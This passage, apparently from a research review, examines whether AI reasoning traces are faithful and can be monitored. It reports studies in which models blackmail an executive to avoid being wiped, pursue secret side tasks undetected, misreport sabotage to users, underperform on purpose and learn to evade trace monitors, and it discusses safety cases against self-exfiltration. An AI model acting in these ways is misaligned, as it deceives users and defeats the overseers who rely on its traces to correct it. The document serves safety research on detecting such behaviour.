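Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied difficulty more systematically. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its trace, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could then ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. Only the last outcome is clear evidence that the trace constrained the answer.

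The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the share of corrupted traces that led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
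| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

The two chatbots, Gemma and Llama, followed errors more often on problem sets that were harder for them. Task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. When Jia and Mu corrupted a number, Gemma followed it 3.9% of the time in grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time in long arithmetic expressions. The distilled model recovered from most errors, and the rate at which it followed them didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

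The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample, two human annotators put Gemma's rate on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The annotators' rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

A model that follows an error also isn't necessarily using the trace to reason. Within MMLU, Gemma followed errors least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts mostly test recall, and some of the corrupted steps were just confident assertions of a wrong option. A model that doesn't know the answer may accept such an assertion because it has no better information.

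A model's initial confidence may therefore explain part of the pattern. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers mostly stayed the same after reasoning when the model held a strong belief about the question, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when its belief was weak. If so, an unchanged answer is a poor indicator of an unfaithful trace.

Inserting text can also make a trace look less important than it is, because a model may disregard a sentence it would never have written. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where models could resort to blackmail, inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and sampled others from the model itself at that point in the trace. The handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text 24.5% of the time, versus 11.4% for the model's own, which also changed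 its final decision much more. Tests that insert mistakes the model didn't make itself may therefore underestimate how much it relies on its trace.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

The experiments described so far relied on hints, altered traces or altered activations. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers no to both questions must be wrong on one of them if X and Y differ in size, even if both traces look sensible.

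For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 99% of runs, often on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. The same fact implies that the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered no in 63% of runs. One trace argued that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other.

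Models also make ordinary mistakes, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned at least 5 percentage points toward yes or no across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is longer.
- The less accurate question was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

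The study tested 15 advanced models and a base model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 4,834 pairs of questions about subjects such as places, films, books and people, with ten responses to each question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
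| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

Earlier versions of the paper reported higher figures, from 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed many questions that had more than one reasonable reading. A human check suggested that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That makes little difference to GPT-4o-mini's result, but it could account for some or all of the unfaithful pairs at the bottom of the table.

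Reasoning models mostly did better than comparable chatbots, but more reasoning didn't always help. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often responded that it lacked the information to answer. With 64,000 tokens, it more often reasoned its way to a yes or no, sometimes using made-up justifications.

The base model had a somewhat higher rate than the chatbot from the same family, so training on human preferences can't be the only source of the problem. This modestly supports the view that pretraining contributes.

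Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, but they acknowledge another explanation. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might determine the answer. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts alone, such as different release dates for the same film. In 18%, the model changed its line of argument without changing the facts, which is harder to explain by recall. The researchers could also predict about two-thirds of the variation in Llama 3.3 70B's leanings from its activations before it began to reason.

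This is good evidence that an undisclosed leaning exists before the trace, but it doesn't establish that the answer was already fixed. A leaning toward "no" could also influence which date the model recalls or which argument it tries first, which would be nudged reasoning. The Gemini example favors nudging, because if the answer had already been fixed at "no", the model would not have answered otherwise in 37% of runs.

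The same paper describes a different mismatch in difficult mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, was asked to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that careful examination had ruled out every n above 1, and gave the right answer, n = 1. One failed example can't establish this, so the written argument probably didn't lead Claude to the answer. When the researchers showed Claude the step in a separate conversation, it recognized the deduction as invalid. Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than chatbots from the same developers.

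### Support that builds sentence by sentence

Macar and colleagues tested how a hint influences a model's answers. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answer MMLU questions 100 times each without a hint and 100 times each with a note that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model chose that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

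They then put the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time with no sentences from the trace and 30% of the time with the first eight. Those eight sentences have raised the rate of the wrong answer by 20 percentage points, even though the model can no longer see the hint.

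Support for the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also wrote "Wait", a word that often marks a change of mind, 30% less often when it had a hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. They regard this as genuine but biased reasoning.

The gradual rise alone doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer. Any trace that ends in a wrong answer will tend to lead a fresh reader toward that answer as they read more of it, whether or not a hint played a part. If the model had settled on the professor's answer at once and written a one-sided case for it, that case could also persuade a copy of the model that had not seen the hint. It would be useful to compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answers without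 a hint.

Better evidence for nudging is that hints leave the model's answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, and even where they work, the same prompt can lead to different answers. The network processes an identical prompt the same way each time, so these differences must come from the random choice of tokens afterward. So the answer was not fully fixed before the trace began, though the model could still have settled on it within the first few sentences.

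The finding may not apply to every reasoning model. In tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, traces steered distilled models toward a hinted answer, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning seemed to favor that answer from the start. Nudging may be typical of distilled models, and rationalization more typical of models trained by reinforcement learning, at least on questions those models can answer quickly.

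Nudged traces are also hard to recognize. In informal tests from the same project, researchers asked other models to find the flaw in these traces' logic. A much smaller model consistently found no flaw. Leading models often agreed with the flawed argument, even when they could easily answer the question on their own.

### The cases a monitor cares about

Rationalization is most common where a model needs little reasoning, so it is less of a problem for monitors that look for complicated plans. Results from the blackmail scenario offer some support for this. In the scenario, a model playing a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the model wiped. Macar and colleagues removed individual sentences from the traces of four open models and let the models continue, repeating this until the removed idea stopped reappearing. Removing statements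 about self-preservation barely affected whether the models chose blackmail, but removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

A monitor can therefore catch sentences that help produce the blackmail if it looks for plans as well as alarming motives. The result also makes it harder to use traces as evidence about a model's goals, because a statement that the model wants to survive may justify a decision it would have made anyway. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no role, since a motive could operate inside the network without depending on the sentence that expresses it.

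Jia and Mu are less optimistic about monitoring. They argue that a trace is uninformative on easy tasks, and that on hard tasks the model acts on its errors before a monitor can step in. Both claims seem too strong. They acknowledge that a model may ignore its trace and still describe its reasoning correctly, and METR's detector identified clues that models had used even when the models didn't need a trace to use them. On hard tasks, a developer can make the model wait until the monitor has read the trace before any action takes effect.

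When a decision needs little reasoning, comparing many cases is more informative than reading one trace closely. For example, asking a question and then its reverse can expose a bias that neither trace shows. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore consider traces more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. An invalid step is a reason to distrust an answer, but a sound argument could still be a rationalization.

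Macar and colleagues applied the same approach to job applications. They had Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés for an IT position, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different sex and ethnicity, and compared the traces for names suggesting a Black woman with those for names suggesting a white man. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision. The analysis was statistical, so it can't rule out that the model reached its decision first and then generated sentences to match. Either way, an auditor could compare hundreds of traces and find a pattern that isn't visible in any one of them.

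Nudges have limits too, since a model must recognize within a single pass which sentence would serve its hidden aim. But small nudges can add up. If a hidden preference changes one decision in ten, a model that makes 1,000 decisions will make about 100 of them differently, each with a plausible trace. Kokotajlo's example of a model that sabotages safety research by choosing fruitless ideas would work this way.

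Rewarding correct answers can discourage a model from following an influence that leads to wrong ones, but only where someone can check the answers. This is often impossible in hiring or in choosing what to research, so developers need some other check on the decisions themselves, even if they have never rewarded or penalized the reasoning trace.

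## Is keeping rewards off the trace necessary, and what must be added?

Shielding is necessary only if every reward on the trace makes misbehavior harder to detect. Baker and colleagues showed that a reward based on a monitor's verdict can have this effect. Since then, two developers have accidentally exposed traces to much weaker optimization pressure, and researchers have designed rewards meant to make traces more informative.

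### The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The accidental grading that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved less than 3.8% of training samples in the affected models. Redwood Research puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5% of trajectories, or complete attempts at a task.

OpenAI concluded that monitorability had not clearly suffered, mainly because the graders' scores did not measurably depend on whether they saw the trace and the models' monitorability scores stayed about level during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

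Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence, but warns that an effect too small to measure could still matter in a very large training run. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace changed a grader's score 1% of the time. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the number of tokens whose reward depended on the trace could be as high as:

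0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion

Redwood thinks this could be more training than almost any study of how quickly such rewards damage monitorability has used. OpenAI ran its own experiments, and in all but one it graded more traces than had been accidentally graded in any released model. The properties it tested, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially, but other properties may change faster.

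The monitorability score could also miss the most important damage. If a model mentions a wish for power in one affected trajectory in a thousand, and the grader penalizes only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish but still reveal hints and cheating as often as before. Its score would then stay the same. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed this kind of statement.

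Anthropic's mistake affected a larger share of training, about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic writes in its risk report on Mythos Preview that the exposed traces all came from computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the code that computed the reward included a preference model, which could have reacted to the trace's content.

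Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Among attempts with long traces, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview is also more capable, so the accident may not have contributed to the increase.

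The UK AI Security Institute found a larger difference when it had models continue work that already included reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its trace and what it told the user disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. All three models had the training error, so the error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers could detect these disagreements only because the trace contained reasoning about sabotage while the message to the user made the work look harmless, so in those cases at least, the trace still revealed more than the output.

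Redwood Research was more critical of Anthropic's procedures than of the probable damage. It estimates that someone who checked 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the problem. If 8% of the inputs contained a trace, the chance of missing them all would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed an earlier error in Opus 4.6's training, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. Developers could catch more of these errors automatically by changing only the trace in many samples and checking whether the reward changes.

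Redwood Research also thinks that spillover and training on earlier models' outputs may well have mattered more than OpenAI's accident, and that focusing too much on direct training would be a mistake. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models early in its training. Those models had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

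These incidents suggest that a grader can see a small share of traces without causing an obvious collapse in monitorability. They provide little evidence about graders that see a large share, and even less about graders that look for misbehavior in the trace and penalize it, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

Final answers give a rough idea of what heavier pressure might do to traces, because developers reward answers for how they read. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) planted misleading cues in medical questions for three models. The models left the cue out of 2–19% of their traces and 10–93% of their final responses. When the cue simply asserted an answer, 61–88% of the responses that didn't mention it had adopted that answer. The difference between traces and final responses is consistent with the idea that rewarding presentation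 discourages disclosure, but as in Young's tests, the two also differ in length and purpose.

### A reward that makes traces more informative

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim that rewards must be kept off the trace. They reward a model based on the content of its trace, and its behavior becomes easier to monitor.

They sample several traces and outputs for the same prompt, then measure how much better each output can be predicted from its own trace than from the group as a whole:

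reward = [log(probability of the output after its own trace) − log(average probability of that output after each trace in the group)] / length of the output

Suppose one of four traces leads a model to fake its test results. The model gives the faked code a probability of 0.8 after that trace and almost 0 after the other three, for an average of 0.2. Before dividing by length, the reward for that trace is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. If all four traces were equally vague and the code had a probability of 0.2 after each, the reward for each trace would be 0.

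The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalizes the model for changing what it outputs after a given trace, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. The reward doesn't use a monitor's verdict, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately made hard to monitor. One was a small coding model trained to cheat on tests while evading a monitor. Another was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers.

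| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding model: false alarms among honest attempts | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer-support model: denials when there is a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-support model: denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding model's score on the measure Guan and colleagues use rose from about 0.01 to 0.36. That is a large recovery, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The researchers have not yet shown that the method helps with failures that arise naturally in stronger models, or that the gains survive further training.

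The reward can also miss unfaithful reasoning, because it measures how well a trace predicts the output, not whether the trace reports what caused it. If a hint leads a model to answer C, a confident argument for C that never mentions the hint can predict the answer as well as a trace that admits using the hint. Both traces would then earn the same reward, as they do under outcome reward.

Still, these results are enough to reject the claim that all rewards on the trace harm monitorability. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that developers should avoid rewards that fall when a trace reveals something unwelcome. A complete ban on trace rewards may still be safer, because developers can't always tell in advance which rewards will have this effect.

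### Training models to disclose

Some researchers would go further and train models to report what they did and why. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, includes honesty training among five sources of evidence for overseeing AI systems. According to Taylor, many of the 25 experts they interviewed thought that training for oversight could become central to oversight as models need written reasoning less. The experts disagreed about whether models would stay honest outside training.

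One way to do this without scoring the trace is to ask for a separate confession after the task. The model lists the instructions it failed to follow and any shortcuts it took, and the reward for the confession depends only on the list's accuracy. Admitting to cheating does not lower the model's reward for the task. A confession can also be useful when the model has written no trace. But the same weights produce the confession and the trace, so training the confession could also change the trace.

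The incentive to confess depends on what the grader can check. If a grader believes a false denial half the time and accepts a true confession 90% of the time, confessing earns more reward on average. Very subtle tampering can reverse this. If the grader notices the tampering only once in 1,000 cases but misunderstands an honest explanation once in 20, a denial earns an average reward of 0.999 and a confession earns 0.95.

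Reports about causes are harder still to check. A grader can confirm that a model faked a test by inspecting the code, but a hiring recommendation doesn't show whether the applicant's name influenced it. If the grader rewards explanations that merely sound right, it will reinforce the habit developers are trying to remove, which is giving plausible explanations whether or not they are true.

Developers can get around this in training by adding a known cause themselves. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran models on the same questions with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the trace from the version with the cue and predicted the answer to the version without it. A trace that attributed the answer to the cue helped the simulator if the cue had changed the answer, but would mislead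 it otherwise. The method therefore discourages traces that falsely blame the cue as well as traces that leave out its influence.

When a trace misled the simulator, the model rewrote the trace to state the cue's influence, and Hase and Potts trained the model on the rewritten version. A monitor's score for detecting the influence of cues rose by 35 points. On more ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement from training on cues that argued for an answer also didn't carry over to cues that argued against one.

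*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), also found narrow learning, though the training had a different aim. The researchers trained models to give the same answer whether or not a cue was present, so that the models would have less influence from the cue to disclose. All four versions of the method reduced the trained cue's influence, but cues pointing to correct answers lost about as much influence as cues pointing to wrong ones. The reduction was usually large when the cue came before the answer options, as in training, and much smaller when it came after them.

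The most encouraging evidence of broader learning comes from Li, Phuong and Tan's *Spilling the Beans* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with a second objective, such as sharing a user's location, and told them to keep it confidential. When questioned afterward, the original model always denied having a second objective, while the trained model almost always admitted it, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

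Reporting a hidden objective is very different from admitting a factual error, so this result suggests that some honesty training can generalize well. But every hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. Li, Phuong and Tan observe that the model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Their experiment doesn't test whether a model can report an aim it acquired in training, or a slight bias that it can't detect in itself. Taylor thinks oversight is usually much harder when a model is unaware of such aims or biases.

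Planted causes therefore solve the grading problem only for the planted examples. A model may learn to disclose professors' opinions and leaked answer keys without learning to disclose everything that influences it. A more capable model might also recognize the planted examples as training and be candid only there. Developers can look for this by testing kinds of influence they never used in training, but they must know the true cause for those tests too.

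Training disclosure into the trace itself has another drawback. Once a model has practiced mentioning hints, hint tests no longer provide independent evidence of its candor. *Loss of Oversight* recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that developers can use them to check the rest. Developers could follow this advice by training confessions, leaving the trace alone, and checking whether the two agree.

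### A safety case in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, starts from the premise that a trace may be unfaithful and asks what would make monitoring it sufficient anyway. A safety case sets out, claim by claim, why an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz's version makes two claims about a dangerous task, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's servers:

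- Inability: the model can't complete the task without written reasoning.
- Detection: if the model writes the reasoning that would make the task possible, a monitor will catch it.

If both hold, the trace doesn't have to be a complete account of the model's computation. It can contain irrelevant steps, and the model can do harmless work silently. For a single attempt, the argument gives a rough limit on the risk:

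chance of undetected success ≤ chance of success without written reasoning + chance that the monitor misses the written reasoning

If these chances are 1% and 5%, the total is at most 6%. But if a model can complete the task silently half the time, even a perfect monitor of its trace can't stop it from succeeding undetected in half of its attempts.

Developers test for inability by running their usual tests of dangerous capabilities without allowing a trace. Schulz warns that the result can be too high if the model reasons in its answer instead. It can be too low if developers don't account for the help from filler tokens, or if the model deliberately does badly.

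For detection, Schulz draws on a series of tests by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help in evading a monitor. They explained the monitoring setup, suggested ways to hide reasoning, and gave the models unmonitored space to plan. They then searched automatically for better strategies, and finally trained the models against the monitor. With enough training, the models could evade it completely.

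Developers therefore can't claim that evasion is impossible, only that their models haven't been under comparable pressure. Shielding helps support that claim. The accidental grading matters more than its measured effects suggest, because a developer that doesn't know how much pressure its traces were under can't make the claim with confidence. Schulz calls comparing these pressures an open problem.

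The three causes of unfaithful traces threaten the two claims in different ways:

| Cause | Effect on the inability claim | Effect on the detection claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten computation | Defeats it when the model can do the whole dangerous task silently | Little effect on steps that the model still has to write |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Defeats it if the settled decision is enough to cause the harm | Little effect if the model needs further written reasoning to act |
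| Habits of explanation learned in pretraining | No direct effect | Weakens it if an innocent explanation persuades the monitor |

Unwritten computation is the most serious threat to this safety case. GPT-6 Astra, whose no-CoT time horizon is several times longer than its predecessors', carried out some attacks on OpenAI's decoy system without a reasoning trace. A time horizon measured on mathematics or puzzles may not apply to hacking, so developers have to test the inability claim for each dangerous task as well as each new model.

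Post-hoc rationalization is less of a problem when a model has to plan the harm in writing. A model might silently decide to steal its weights and write a false reason for opening a file, but still have to work out the theft in its trace. A monitor can then catch the plan without knowing when the model made the decision. With a harmful recommendation, the decision itself does the damage, so the model never needed the trace. A good test of whether the model could make the recommendation without the trace should have revealed this.

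Nudged reasoning can get past both parts. A model that sabotages research by choosing fruitless ideas may need its trace to do the research, so it would pass the inability test. Its trace would contain only ordinary scientific reasoning, so the monitor would have nothing to catch. Schulz accepts that developers need a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that doesn't involve reasoning a monitor can recognize.

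Anthropic uses a weaker version of the two-part argument for Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't consider reading the trace a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general, but the model seems unable to hide long sequential reasoning in its text. When researchers replaced its traces on mathematics problems with paraphrases, the model did just as well, so it was probably not storing information in its choice of words. Anthropic therefore expects the model to be much worse at complex tasks when it has to do them covertly.

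Anthropic also acknowledges that subtle underperformance may not need much reasoning, and that its tests may not match the real danger. In those tests, the secret is in the prompt, which may make it harder for the model to avoid mentioning it. Average success rates can be misleading if a model chooses when to act. When Mythos Preview was prompted to attempt a side task only if it was confident of going undetected, it attempted just one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate in another test, so this result may have been a coincidence.

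### Evidence from outside the trace

Reading a network's internal activity can reveal things that the trace omits. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, such readings suggested that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, but didn't write this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral tests.

A simpler method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the model's behavior from its activations. Anwar and colleagues compared one with two trace monitors on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The task was to predict whether a small reasoning model's responses would be safe, and guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. Before their training, the monitors scored 61% and 64%, while the probe scored 71%.

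Probes also face the problem of unknown causes, because researchers need labeled examples to train them. A probe for unsafe responses is fairly easy to build because people can judge the responses, but a probe for an unknown bias is harder. Developers also have to keep probes out of the reward, or the model may learn to evade them too. Taylor reports that simple probes are starting to reach production, but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses.

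Monitoring actions provides a minimum level of oversight that doesn't depend on the trace. It works best when the harmful action is obvious, such as deleting a log or sending data to an outside server. It is much weaker when each action is defensible on its own and the harm comes from the pattern of actions.

These methods are most useful together if they fail for different reasons. If an action monitor and a probe each miss 20% of violations independently, both will miss only 4%. If they always miss the same violations, using both catches nothing more than using one. Developers therefore have to test the methods on known misbehavior to measure how much their failures overlap.

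Developers can also support the inability claim by using a smaller model that reasons at length, if they accept the extra computation and the monitorability tax that Guan and colleagues describe. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for an AI agent with access to sensitive systems, but they are harder to justify for every routine request.
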